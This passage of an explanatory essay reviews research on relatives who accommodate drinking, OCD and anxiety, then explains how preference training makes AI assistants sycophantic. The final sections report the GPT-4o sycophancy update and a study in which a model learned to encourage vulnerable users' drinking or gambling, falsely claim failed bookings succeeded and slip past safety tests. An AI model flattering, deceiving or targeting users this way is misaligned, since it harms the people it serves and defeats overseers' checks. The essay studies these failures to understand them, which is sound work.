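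Most of the individual trials compared CRAFT with other help for relatives. *Community reinforcement training for family and significant others of drug abusers* (Kirby, Marlowe and colleagues, 1999) used twelve-step meetings as the comparison. *Analyzing Components of Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT)* (Kirby, Benishek and colleagues, 2017) tested the full programme against a much shorter version and against Al-Anon or Nar-Anon facilitation (Nar-Anon is the equivalent organisation for relatives of drug users). The Danish team led by Hellum compared therapist sessions with a self-help book on the same topics. *Community Reinforcement and Family Training versus counselling for parents* (Siljeholm, Edvardsson and colleagues, 2024) was a Swedish trial with parents of people aged 18 to 24. The most recent trial, *Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT) goes digital*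 (Macky, Kirby and colleagues, 2026), put the programme online for relatives of people with opioid problems.

| Trial | Relatives | Entered treatment with CRAFT | Entered treatment with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, 1999 | 130 | 64% | 30% Johnson, 13% Al-Anon facilitation |
| Kirby and colleagues, 1999 | 32 | 64% | 17% twelve-step meetings |
| Kirby and colleagues, 2017 | 115 | 62% | 63% short version, 37% Al-Anon or Nar-Anon facilitation |
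| Hellum and colleagues, 2022 | 249 | 29% | 15% self-help book |
| Siljeholm and colleagues, 2024 | 113 | 33% | 31% counselling |
| Macky and colleagues, 2026 | 45 | 77% in groups, 73% individually | 40% online peer support |

CRAFT had its largest advantage over approaches that don't ask relatives to influence the drinker. It had no advantage in a Swedish trial that compared it with another structured programme. Counsellors in that programme took the parents' worries seriously, discussed how the parents responded to the drug use, looked at the young person's social network and encouraged family activities. The researchers stopped recruiting at 70% of the planned number because an interim analysis showed no difference between the groups. They counted helplines and support groups as treatment, so a strict definition of treatment doesn't explain the low treatment rates in both groups.

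The Danish result is less clear, because the trial was smaller than planned and only 60% of the relatives answered the three-month follow-up. The difference between 29% and 15% was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a large benefit or with none. By six months the gap had narrowed to 43% against 32%. The researchers thought Denmark's free and easily available treatment was a more plausible reason for the low rate than too few sessions. People who were easy to persuade may already have gone into treatment, and 40% of the drinkers had been treated before. The trial offered six sessions, and in 2017 the short version had matched the full programme in four to six.

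The online figures look like a return to the stronger earlier results, but with 15 relatives in each group the differences were not statistically significant. We The Village, the company behind the online programme, has an obvious interest in the result, and one of the trial's main researchers, Kimberly Kirby, is its chief research officer. The company says in *Families Can Help Loved Ones Enter Treatment* that it completed a full-scale trial in late 2024 and that the results await publication. Meyers himself co-authored the 1999, 2017 and 2026 trials. The Danish and Swedish teams, who had not developed CRAFT, got the least favourable results.

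### Whether less shielding is the cause

In most of these studies, drinkers counted as having entered treatment if they attended at least one session. Researchers usually relied on the relative's report of this, since they seldom spoke to the drinker. One session is a useful start, but it doesn't mean the person is drinking less. In the 2017 trial, Kirby and colleagues found that drug use fell over time in all three groups, with no difference between them, even though far more people had entered treatment in two of the groups.

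The trials also don't show which part of CRAFT gets drinkers into treatment. A relative who completes it has stopped making excuses for the drinker, but she has also become kinder, learned when to raise the subject and found a clinic. Few researchers have checked whether trained relatives shield the drinker less, or whether those who shield least are more likely to succeed. The comparison with Al-Anon can't show whether shielding less matters, because the relatives in that group had also heard that they shouldn't cover up. The short version tested in 2017 concentrated on getting the drinker into treatment. Its success suggests that weeks of practice with rewards and consequences may not be necessary for that, though they could still affect the drinking later.

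Parents' accounts are consistent with this. For *'Before, we ended up in conflicts, now we can provide support'*, Siljeholm, Eckerström and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten parents from the Swedish trial. The parents found the sessions on communication and on rewarding sobriety the most helpful. They found some parts of the programme hard to carry out because they feared making their child's health worse. Interviews with ten volunteers can't establish cause, but the parents' fear is reasonable, and it would make withdrawing help harder than offering praise.

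Researchers have also studied which families succeed in getting a drinker into treatment. *Potential predictors affecting outcomes in a randomized controlled trial of support programs* (Siljeholm and Hammarberg, 2025) found that the strongest predictor was whether the young person had been in treatment before, which raised the odds of entry about fourfold. Parents' confidence in their own parenting may also have helped, but the evidence was weaker, and the two factors together explained only 16% of the variation. Being in the CRAFT group did not predict entry. A Danish study, *Potential factors affecting the impact of community reinforcement and family training* (Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues, 2024), found that the odds of treatment entry were about twice as high when the drinker knew that the relative was getting help. Openness may put gentle pressure on a drinker, or couples who can talk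 about the problem may already be closer to solving it.

The relatives' new habits may also need upkeep. Recovery Research Institute's *Can telehealth-delivered CRAFT improve the well-being of friends and families* describes an Australian trial with 126 relatives in rural areas. After six weeks of online sessions with a practitioner, they were less depressed and more satisfied with life than people on a waiting list, and those gains mostly lasted. They had also become better at tackling problems directly, but six weeks later they were worse at it than when they started.

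Researchers could test the effect of shielding on its own by giving every relative the same training in kindness and timing, teaching only half of them to stop covering up for the drinker, and tracking the drinking for a year.

### What a helper should do instead

Until someone runs that trial, the best approach seems to be to stay warm, stop shielding the person and help them towards treatment. In the 1999 trial, this combination did far better than detachment, and better than a confrontation that most relatives never carried out. Other good counselling may work just as well.

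An assistant could follow some of this advice by declining to write the husband's flu note, staying friendly, and offering to help him plan an honest call or find a clinic. Rewarding sobriety would be harder, because a helper has to know when the person is sober. Archer and colleagues suggest that relatives of gamblers may struggle partly because gambling is harder to notice than drunkenness. A chatbot whose only information is what the husband types has the same difficulty noticing his drinking.

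## Relatives and friends who reassure: obsessive-compulsive disorder, anxiety and depression

Psychologists who study accommodation suspect that a father can keep his daughter frightened by reassuring her that the front door is locked. Unlike a wife who knowingly covers for her husband by telling his employer that he has flu, the father is telling the truth, and most people would think him a good father for it. Some researchers on childhood anxiety have treated only the parents and then measured the child's symptoms. Such evidence is scarce in research on drinking, where the CRAFT trials mostly counted whether the drinker entered treatment.

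### One question at bedtime

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted, frightening thoughts, called obsessions, and feel driven to do things that ease the fear, called compulsions. Washing and checking are familiar compulsions, but asking for reassurance can be one too.

Suppose a ten-year-old girl goes to bed at nine. A few minutes later it occurs to her that the front door may be open and that a man could come in and hurt her parents. Her heart races and she feels she has to know, so she calls downstairs to ask whether the door is locked. Her father locked it at eight and tells her so, and her fear drops within seconds.

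By quarter past nine she is in doubt again. Perhaps he meant the back door, or perhaps he said yes without looking so that she would go to sleep. She asks again, and this time he gets up and checks, because his yes reassured her only briefly. A few months later he may be rattling the handle loudly enough for her to hear, and sending her a photo of the bolt when he works late. Each answer ends both her fear and the interruption to his evening, so this is the same double loop as in the Monday phone call, although here nobody has to lie.

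The doubt returns partly because her father can only tell her about the lock, and she wants to be certain that nothing bad will happen, which nobody can promise. Repetition may also weaken her confidence. In a 2003 experiment, the Dutch psychologists Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt had healthy volunteers check a virtual gas stove repeatedly. The volunteers remembered the last check as accurately as people who had been checking something else, but the memory was less vivid and they trusted it less. This suggests that going over an accurate memory too often can make a person doubt it. The volunteers were checking for themselves, though, so hearing a father's answer many times may not have the same effect.

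### Why an answer may block learning

In exposure therapy, a person faces what she fears without her usual protection. For OCD, therapists combine this with response prevention, which means she doesn't carry out the compulsion. The therapist first helps her make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, such as that she will panic until morning if she doesn't ask about the door. Predicting a burglary is less useful, because burglaries are rare and one quiet night proves little. On the first night she is miserable for 40 minutes and then falls asleep, so she sees for herself that her prediction was wrong.

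On an ordinary night she also falls asleep and nobody breaks in, but she can attribute that to her father's answer. She never finds out what would have happened without it.

The psychologist Michelle Craske and her colleagues explain exposure as inhibitory learning. In their account, the girl learns a new association that competes with her old one between the door and danger. The old one remains, which is why fear can return in a strange house or after a long gap, and why therapists have people practise in several places. The evidence that exposure works is strong, but researchers are less sure that failed predictions are the main reason.

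Weeks, Sakmar and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Family Accommodation and Separation Anxiety* that accommodation could interfere with this kind of learning by giving a child fewer chances to test her fears. It may also give her the impression that her parents think she can't cope. The researchers studied 243 clinically anxious children aged 6 to 12. Those whose mothers accommodated more had more separation anxiety, and the relationship was about twice as steep among children who felt less secure with their parents. A child who doubts that her mother will come back can only learn otherwise if her mother sometimes leaves. But the study measured everything at one time, so it couldn't test this explanation.

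If the girl heard her father come in late and doesn't know whether he locked up, his answer gives her information and isn't accommodation. Spencer, Guzick and colleagues (2026) define accommodation by its function, as family behaviour that makes it easier for a young person to avoid things out of anxiety. By that definition, the same answer may be harmless the first time the father gives it and a problem the fifth time.

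### Detecting accommodation

Lisa Calvocoressi and her colleagues developed the first Family Accommodation Scale in the 1990s for relatives of people with OCD. The psychologist Eli Lebowitz and his colleagues at Yale later adapted it for childhood anxiety. The parent questionnaire, *Family Accommodation Scale* (2025), has 13 items. Nine ask how often a parent does things such as reassuring the child or helping the child avoid something. Parents rate each of these nine from 0 ("never") to 4 ("daily"), for a total of up to 36.

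For *Frequency and Correlates of Fathers' Accommodation in Pediatric Anxiety Disorders* (Alcan, Anderson and Lebowitz, 2021), both parents of 69 children at an American anxiety clinic filled in the scale. The table shows the share of parents who reported doing each thing at least three times a week.

| What the parent did | Mothers | Fathers |
|---|---|---|
| Reassured the child | 80% | 70% |
| Took part in behaviours related to the child's anxiety | 52% | 29% |
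| Helped the child avoid things that might cause more anxiety | 48% | 16% |
| Changed the family routine | 36% | 25% |
| Did things that would usually be the child's responsibility | 33% | 25% |
| Changed their own work schedule | 25% | 12% |

Reassurance was easily the most common form of accommodation. It also takes the least effort, so parents may not notice how often they do it. A worksheet from Baylor College of Medicine (2023) charts a fictional mother's day to help them notice. She repeatedly answers her son Neil's questions about her safety, replies at once when he texts to ask where she is, and stays at home more often so that he won't be alone.

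The last three items on the scale cover how the child reacted when the parent did not help. Among the mothers, 74% said that the child became at least moderately distressed, 61% that the child's anxiety got at least moderately worse, and 30% that the child was at least moderately angry or abusive. The fathers' figures were 46%, 43% and 28%. Clinicians need this information because a parent whose child screams for an hour will need a different plan from one whose child sulks. The child's reactions also help to explain why the parent keeps giving in.

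Clinicians usually ask more than one member of the family, since relatives often disagree. Alcan and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.44 between mothers' and fathers' totals, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Each parent was rating their own behaviour, so some of the disagreement was probably real. Mothers and children differ even when describing the same behaviour. The children's version, *Family Accommodation Scale Anxiety (Child-Report)* (2025), includes an item on how often a parent told them that they didn't need to worry. In *Parent-Child Agreement on Family Accommodation Differentially Predicts Outcomes*, Zilcha-Mano, Shimshoni and colleagues (2020) compared the parent and child versions in 104 families and found correlations of only 0.09 to 0.15. A sleepy child may not remember what her mother did at bedtime, and she may not know what her mother arranged with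 the school. She may also see an answer about the door as ordinary.

### Which comes first, severity or accommodation?

Families accommodate more when symptoms are worse. *Family accommodation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2024), a meta-analysis of 108 studies with 8,928 people who had OCD, found a correlation of 0.42 between accommodation and symptom severity. This is a solid relationship, but most of the variation between families remains unexplained.

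Part of the link between accommodation and symptoms may also depend on who fills in the forms. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues found that mothers' reports of accommodation correlated at 0.42 with the mothers' ratings of their children's anxiety, but at only 0.20 with the children's ratings. A worried mother may notice more accommodation as well as more anxiety. A second meta-analysis, *Pooled frequency meta-analysis of family-accommodation (FA) in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD)* (2025), covered 39 studies and found no significant link between how often families accommodated and how severe the OCD was. It concluded that accommodation may be a by-product of OCD. The two meta-analyses can both be right if the second compared study averages, because a relationship between individual families can easily disappear in averages.

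Age also seems to matter. *Moderating Effects of Age and Gender* reports that accommodation was more strongly associated with obsessive-compulsive symptoms at about 15 than at about 12, after controlling for general anxiety and depression. Most parents reassure small children, so a nightly question about the door is probably weaker evidence of the disorder in a six-year-old than in a teenager.

None of this shows that accommodation makes symptoms worse. Severe symptoms could produce more accommodation without being worsened by it, since a girl who screams for two hours will get more answers than one who grumbles. The 2024 meta-analysis offers some support for this view. Accommodation fell substantially after individual therapy for the person with OCD, as we would expect if relatives accommodate less when symptoms ease. Accommodation before treatment also didn't predict how much people's OCD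 improved, although Alcan and colleagues cite several studies in which more accommodation went with worse results.

Repeated measurements give a better idea of whether anxiety or accommodation comes first. *Bidirectional Relationship Between Family Accommodation and Youth Anxiety During Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment* followed 73 anxious young people through ten therapy sessions. Higher anxiety at one session predicted more accommodation at the next (standardised effect 0.23), and more accommodation predicted higher anxiety at the next (0.11). Both effects are small and their margins of error overlap, so the child's influence on the parent may not be the larger one. Oddly, parents' accommodation and children's anxiety were unrelated within any single session. All the young people were in treatment, which might have changed both.

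*Family and Couple Integrated Cognitive-Behavioural Therapy for Adults with OCD* reports that hostility from relatives, like accommodation, is associated with worse symptoms and worse treatment results. This gives relatives a reason to be careful about replacing accommodation with strictness. A father who shouts that the door is locked and he never wants to hear about it again has stopped accommodating his daughter's OCD, but he has frightened her in another way.

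### Treating only the parents

The strongest evidence that parents' responses matter comes from SPACE (Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions), a treatment developed by Lebowitz and his colleagues in which the therapist works only with the parents. *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety* (Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to SPACE or to cognitive-behavioural therapy (CBT), the standard psychological treatment.

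The trial compared changing parents' behaviour with treating the child. In the SPACE group, parents had 12 weekly sessions about their own behaviour. In the CBT group, the children had 12 sessions that included exposure. Their mothers met the therapist three times for about 20 minutes, and according to Zilcha-Mano and colleagues, the therapists were instructed not to suggest changes in parenting.

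This noninferiority trial tested whether SPACE was worse than CBT by more than a margin set in advance. Ratings from parents, children and independent evaluators all showed that it was not. Parents in both groups accommodated less by the end, and the drop was larger with SPACE.

Children in the SPACE group improved although no therapist had treated them, which suggests that accommodation is not only a by-product of anxiety. But the trial had no untreated group, and some children would probably have improved anyway. SPACE also teaches parents to be more supportive, which may help by itself. The SPACE and CBT children did about equally well, even though the SPACE parents had cut back more on accommodation, so accommodation is probably not all that matters. Children in CBT may have become less afraid through exposure and then asked for less help.

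A treatment that works as well as CBT is useful to families mainly because many children need an alternative. In *Supportive parenting can reduce child's anxiety*, Hicklin quotes Lebowitz as saying that only half of children respond to CBT or medication. Some children also refuse to see a therapist, and their parents can start SPACE without them.

Later studies are less impressive. In *Tele-SPACE*, De la Fontaine, Cohen and colleagues (2025) gave the treatment to groups of parents by video at an Israeli public hospital. Among 50 mothers who finished, average ratings of the child's anxiety fell from about 31 to 23 on a scale where 25 suggests a clinical problem. The children's own ratings fell only from 30 to 26. The mothers may have been readier to see a change after working hard for 16 weeks, and the study had no comparison group.

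In *Comparison of the effectiveness of online supportive parenting intervention (SPACE)*, Ghodrat, Aghebati and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned Iranian parents to SPACE or to another parenting programme, From Timid to Tiger. Among the 49 who finished, From Timid to Tiger reduced both anxiety and accommodation more than SPACE did. However, the published session list for the SPACE group includes star charts, child-centred play and time out, much like the other programme. Accommodation isn't on the list, so it is hard to know what the trial compared.

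*A Qualitative Study of Participant Feedback on an Acceptance and Commitment Therapy* notes that adding parent training to children's CBT has not improved its short-term results. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues suggest that parental involvement may help only when therapists deal directly with accommodation. That would fit the SPACE results, but to be sure, researchers would have to compare parental involvement with and without direct work on accommodation.

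### Refusing warmly

In SPACE, parents change what they say before they change what they do. They learn to make supportive statements, which acknowledge the child's distress and express confidence that she can cope with it. The father might tell his daughter that he can see she is frightened and knows she can get through the fear. If he only acknowledged her fear, she might conclude that there was something to be afraid of. If he only expressed confidence, he could sound as if he hadn't noticed how bad she felt. The statement doesn't mention the lock, so he can repeat it without answering her question.

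*Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Veeger, Stapersma and colleagues, 2025), the plan for a Dutch study of SPACE, describes the next steps. Parents keep a diary of their accommodations, choose one to reduce and work out a detailed plan with the therapist. Then they tell the child about the plan in a letter. The father's letter might say that from Monday he will answer the question about the door once each evening, and after that he will tell her he loves her and knows she can manage. He doesn't ask her to stop being afraid or even to stop asking, and he can keep his side of the plan whatever she does.

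On Monday she asks a second time, gets the supportive statement and bursts into tears. By ten o'clock she is on the stairs shouting that he doesn't care if they all die. For moments like this, SPACE borrows from nonviolent resistance, in which people in a conflict concentrate on changing their own behaviour. He can wait to respond instead of arguing with her on the stairs. The next day he can tell her, calmly and without accusing her, that the shouting was serious. Parents also recruit supporters, so her grandmother might ring to say she has heard how hard Monday was and is proud of her. If he gives in at half past ten, she learns that an hour and a half of protest works, and intermittent reinforcement will probably make Tuesday worse.

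Some children threaten to hurt themselves when accommodation stops. SPACE teaches parents to respond to such threats without abandoning the plan. But Veeger and colleagues exclude children who are acutely suicidal, and the Israeli clinic excluded those at high risk of harming themselves or others. These studies therefore provide no basis for withholding comfort from someone in immediate danger.

The Dutch researchers plan to treat 25 families of children with OCD. Most of the children either didn't improve with other treatment or couldn't manage it. Parents and children will answer a few questions three times a week, 72 times in all, and the families will wait four, six or eight weeks before treatment starts. If the children's symptoms begin to fall soon after the parents carry out their plan, and not before, that would be better evidence that the plan helped than comparing scores at the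 beginning and end.

### Friends who go over it together

Friends can also keep a worry going, often without reassuring anyone. Two 14-year-old girls may spend an evening discussing why a third girl hasn't replied to a message. They reread it, guess at what she meant last week and agree that it feels awful. In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose named this co-rumination, which she defined as discussing problems excessively with a friend, including going over the same problem repeatedly, speculating about it and dwelling on bad feelings.

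Rose gave questionnaires to 608 American schoolchildren between about 8 and 15 years old. Those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Girls reported more co-rumination than boys, especially in adolescence. Rose surveyed the children only once, so she couldn't tell whether co-rumination led to the symptoms or unhappy children had more to talk about.

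Rose, Carlson and Waller followed 813 children for six months and published the results in 2007. Girls who co-ruminated more at the start became closer to their friends, but their symptoms of depression and anxiety also increased. For boys, only the closeness increased. The researchers didn't assign anyone to co-ruminate, so something else about the girls' lives might explain both changes. Still, a girl who judged these conversations by how close she felt to her friend would have thought they were going well.

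The father answers his daughter's question about the door to end the conversation, but the relief makes her ask again. In co-rumination, the friends prolong the conversation and probably find the closeness rewarding enough to return to it the next evening. A helper could make either mistake, by settling a question too quickly or by discussing it endlessly.

### When the listener gets tired

Depressed people often seek reassurance that others care about them. A man might ask his girlfriend whether she really loves him, then wonder whether she said yes out of pity and ask again. In 1976 the psychologist James Coyne proposed that this can drive others away. In his account, friends and relatives feel both sorry for the person and irritated, so their reassurance sounds less and less sincere. The depressed person notices and asks more often, and eventually the others withdraw.

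Coyne tested part of this by having 45 women students each talk on the phone for 20 minutes with a stranger, who was either a depressed patient, a patient who wasn't depressed or someone who wasn't a patient. Students who had spoken to a depressed patient felt more depressed, anxious and hostile afterwards, and were less willing to have further contact. Segrin and Dillard reviewed this research in 1992 and found better support for the rejection than for the spread of low mood.

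In 1992, Thomas Joiner and his colleagues published a study of reassurance seeking among American college students and their roommates. Mildly depressed men were more likely to be rejected by their roommates if they sought a lot of reassurance and had low self-esteem. The researchers didn't find this among women. In a 2008 meta-analysis, Starr and Davila found a correlation of 0.32 between excessive reassurance seeking and depression, but only 0.14 between reassurance seeking and rejection. The weak link with rejection suggests that most listeners don't leave because of the questions, though some tire of them.

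A tired listener's rejection can hurt a depressed person badly and may confirm his worst belief about himself. Tiredness also limits how much reassurance he gets. A girlfriend who has work in the morning may stop answering at midnight, and he then has to get through the rest of the night without more reassurance. A chatbot has no such limit unless its developers build one.

### What to look for in a reassuring helper

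Reassurance should bring relief within minutes but leave the worry in place over weeks. The father can't tell from the bedtime conversation alone whether he is helping, because his daughter calms down either way. He would learn more from counting how often she asks in March and again in May. If she asks less often in May, his answers are probably doing little harm.

The most distressed people probably also receive the most reassurance, because others respond to distress by reassuring. A survey that finds severe anxiety among people who get a lot of reassurance therefore can't show how much of the anxiety the reassurance caused. Researchers would need to know how anxious these people were beforehand, and preferably to change the amount of reassurance and measure whether their anxiety changed.

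A person's satisfaction with support is a poor guide to whether it helps them. Alcan and colleagues note that anxious children report feeling less anxious when their mothers accommodate, and want them to continue. Similarly, *The Dark Side of Helping Behaviors* (Calkins and Brock, 2020), the small Nebraska study that linked partners' support to drinking, measured good support largely by whether partners gave the help people wanted, which included being told that everything would be okay. Satisfaction isn't a sign of harm either, since parents in the SPACE trial were also highly satisfied. High ratings can accompany both helpful and harmful support, which is a problem for anyone who trains a helper on ratings.

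## How an assistant learns to give way: preference training and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Suppose the hung-over husband asks an assistant, instead of his wife, to write the note telling his manager that he has a fever. Whether the assistant writes it depends partly on the ratings used in training, and we can work out their effect on this request with simple arithmetic.

### From a rater's choice to a habit

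Before preference training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text (pretraining) and then to imitate example answers written by people or other models (supervised fine-tuning). By then it can hold a conversation, and it might answer the husband's request in either of two ways. The accommodating reply is the note he asked for. In the honest reply, the model says something kind, refuses to invent a fever and offers to help him write a truthful message.

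The developers show both replies to a rater, who picks the better one. They collect many thousands of such choices on all sorts of requests and train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score that fits the choices. The usual formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score rises above B's. If 60% of raters prefer the accommodating reply, turning the formula round gives the gap between the scores:

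score of A − score of B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The developers then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher. If they pursued the score alone, the model might drift into strange text that happens to score well, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They try to maximise

average score − penalty weight × distance from the starting model

Here the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. This problem has a known solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference training. In the best possible result, each reply's new probability is proportional to

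starting probability × exp(score / penalty weight)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the gap of 0.41 is multiplied by ten, so the odds change by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the starting model was equally likely to produce either reply, the trained model is about 58 times as likely to produce the accommodating one as the other.

| Penalty weight | Odds of the accommodating reply | Share of users who get it |
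|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

Forty percent of raters preferred the honest reply, but at a weight of 0.1 fewer than 2% of users would get it. The result also depends on the starting model. If it wrote the note in only 1% of tries, the same training would raise that to about 37%.

Real training is messier than this example, because a model can write the note in thousands of ways, or write half of it and add a warning. The example also assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly and that training reaches the optimum. Shapira and his colleagues make similar assumptions and warn that limited data and computing power could change the result. The size of the effect is only illustrative, because the 60% and the even starting odds are invented and a weight of 0.1 means little without the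 scale of the scores. The direction is more reliable, because with only two possible replies, any majority for the note makes it more likely, whatever the weight.

### What an immediate rating leaves out

The rater chooses within a minute or two of reading the replies. Suppose the note works, the husband keeps drinking on Sundays, and in June he gets a final warning. The rater made the choice months earlier, and nothing in the training connects the warning to it. A thoughtful rater might foresee the trouble and pick the honest reply, and developers can instruct raters to look ahead. But the rating would then record a guess about harm, and whether the harm later happened would not change it.

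Users' own ratings are probably worse in this respect. The husband presses thumbs-up at five past seven, when his fear has just faded, so he is rating his relief. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that when people rate answers to their own questions, someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. They expect such ratings to produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent people, but this is still a conjecture.

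A company could measure later harm by following willing users for several months, as the father could count his daughter's questions in March and again in May. This would take far longer than collecting clicks, and the company would need to know a good deal about users' lives.

### Whether people prefer agreement

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). In it, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested five assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants gave an argument more favourable feedback when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

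To find out whether human choices could be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies that people had already compared. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and they checked which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also rewarded truthfulness. Even a six-point effect can matter, because in the formula above a 56% preference turns even odds into about 11 to 1.

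Users are often right, though, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, took this into account. In the Anthropic data that Sharma's team had used, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on models' answers, and only 1.5 points in a dataset collected in five countries to capture diverse values. Some of this preference for agreement was for agreeing with people who were right.

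When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, such as a lie to a manager, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while people in the five-country dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Developers can therefore influence how much flattery they reward by choosing which raters to use and what instructions to give them.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. The mechanism in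 the worked example therefore seems to be real, but on most factual mistakes it pushes the model towards correcting the user.

They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of any reply that agrees with the user's mistake. For the fever note, the equivalent amount would be 0.41, which would bring the odds back to even. In practice, developers would need a reliable way to detect unwarranted agreement, which is difficult when a reply agrees only by leaving something out.

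### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. By Friday the update had reached everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

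OpenAI was already training its models on several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

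The worked example, with invented numbers, shows how adding a signal that looks harmless could do this. Suppose the main signal scores the honest reply 0.3 higher than the fever note. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the honest reply is about 20 times as likely as the note. Suppose we then add a thumbs signal that scores the note 0.5 higher, and give the two signals equal weight. The note's average score is now 0.1 higher, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely as the honest reply, even though the main signal has not changed.

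OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but the trial measured much the same thing as the thumbs data, so it was unlikely to catch a fault that people enjoyed. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

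Most of this comes only from OpenAI, which called its explanation an early assessment. Its account doesn't report any tests that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed. Still, the company had little reason to exaggerate its own mistake, and its explanation fits the theory.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch. When it updated ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model in October 2025, it also introduced a test for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

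### Harm aimed at the users who reward it

The April update changed ChatGPT for everyone, so people noticed within days. Training on users' ratings could also produce a fault that only a few users see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users because an experiment on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical.

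The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model replied to users played by another language model, which rated the replies in that role. They then trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, and ran another round. They used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. In one, a user looked for therapy-like help with a problem such as drinking, gambling or anger. In another, the assistant tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error.

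At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful or false responses. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging some of them to drink or gamble and telling others that their failed travel bookings had gone through.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. A minority, whose profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage those habits in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could distinguish them because each conversation opened with background notes about the user, much like those a chatbot's memory might hold. The result also held when the notes left out descriptions such as "gullible".

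Feedback from 98% of users couldn't override feedback from the other 2%, because preference training adjusts the probabilities of replies to a particular prompt, which includes the background notes. If a vulnerable user's notes differ enough from other people's, a model can score well with both groups by treating them differently. Paid raters present less of a risk here, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

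Published tests of sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the harm, because the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original. Adding standard safety examples did little to stop the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model began to talk users out of booking at all.

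The experiment shows what training could do if a few users rewarded harmful replies, but not how many real people would, because the researchers set up the simulated users to reward them. The therapy conversations consisted of a single reply each, and attempts to train over as many as ten exchanges were too unstable to be informative. The models were small, although Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. A company would probably notice if its assistant openly encouraged people to drink, but it would find it much harder to detect that the assistant agreed a little more with a vulnerable person than with other users.

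### How much preference training adds

Most sycophancy may begin before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. On three sycophancy tests, every model already scored at least 92% as high after supervised fine-tuning as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, one model's largest increase came after preference training, when its developers rewarded answers that a computer could check.

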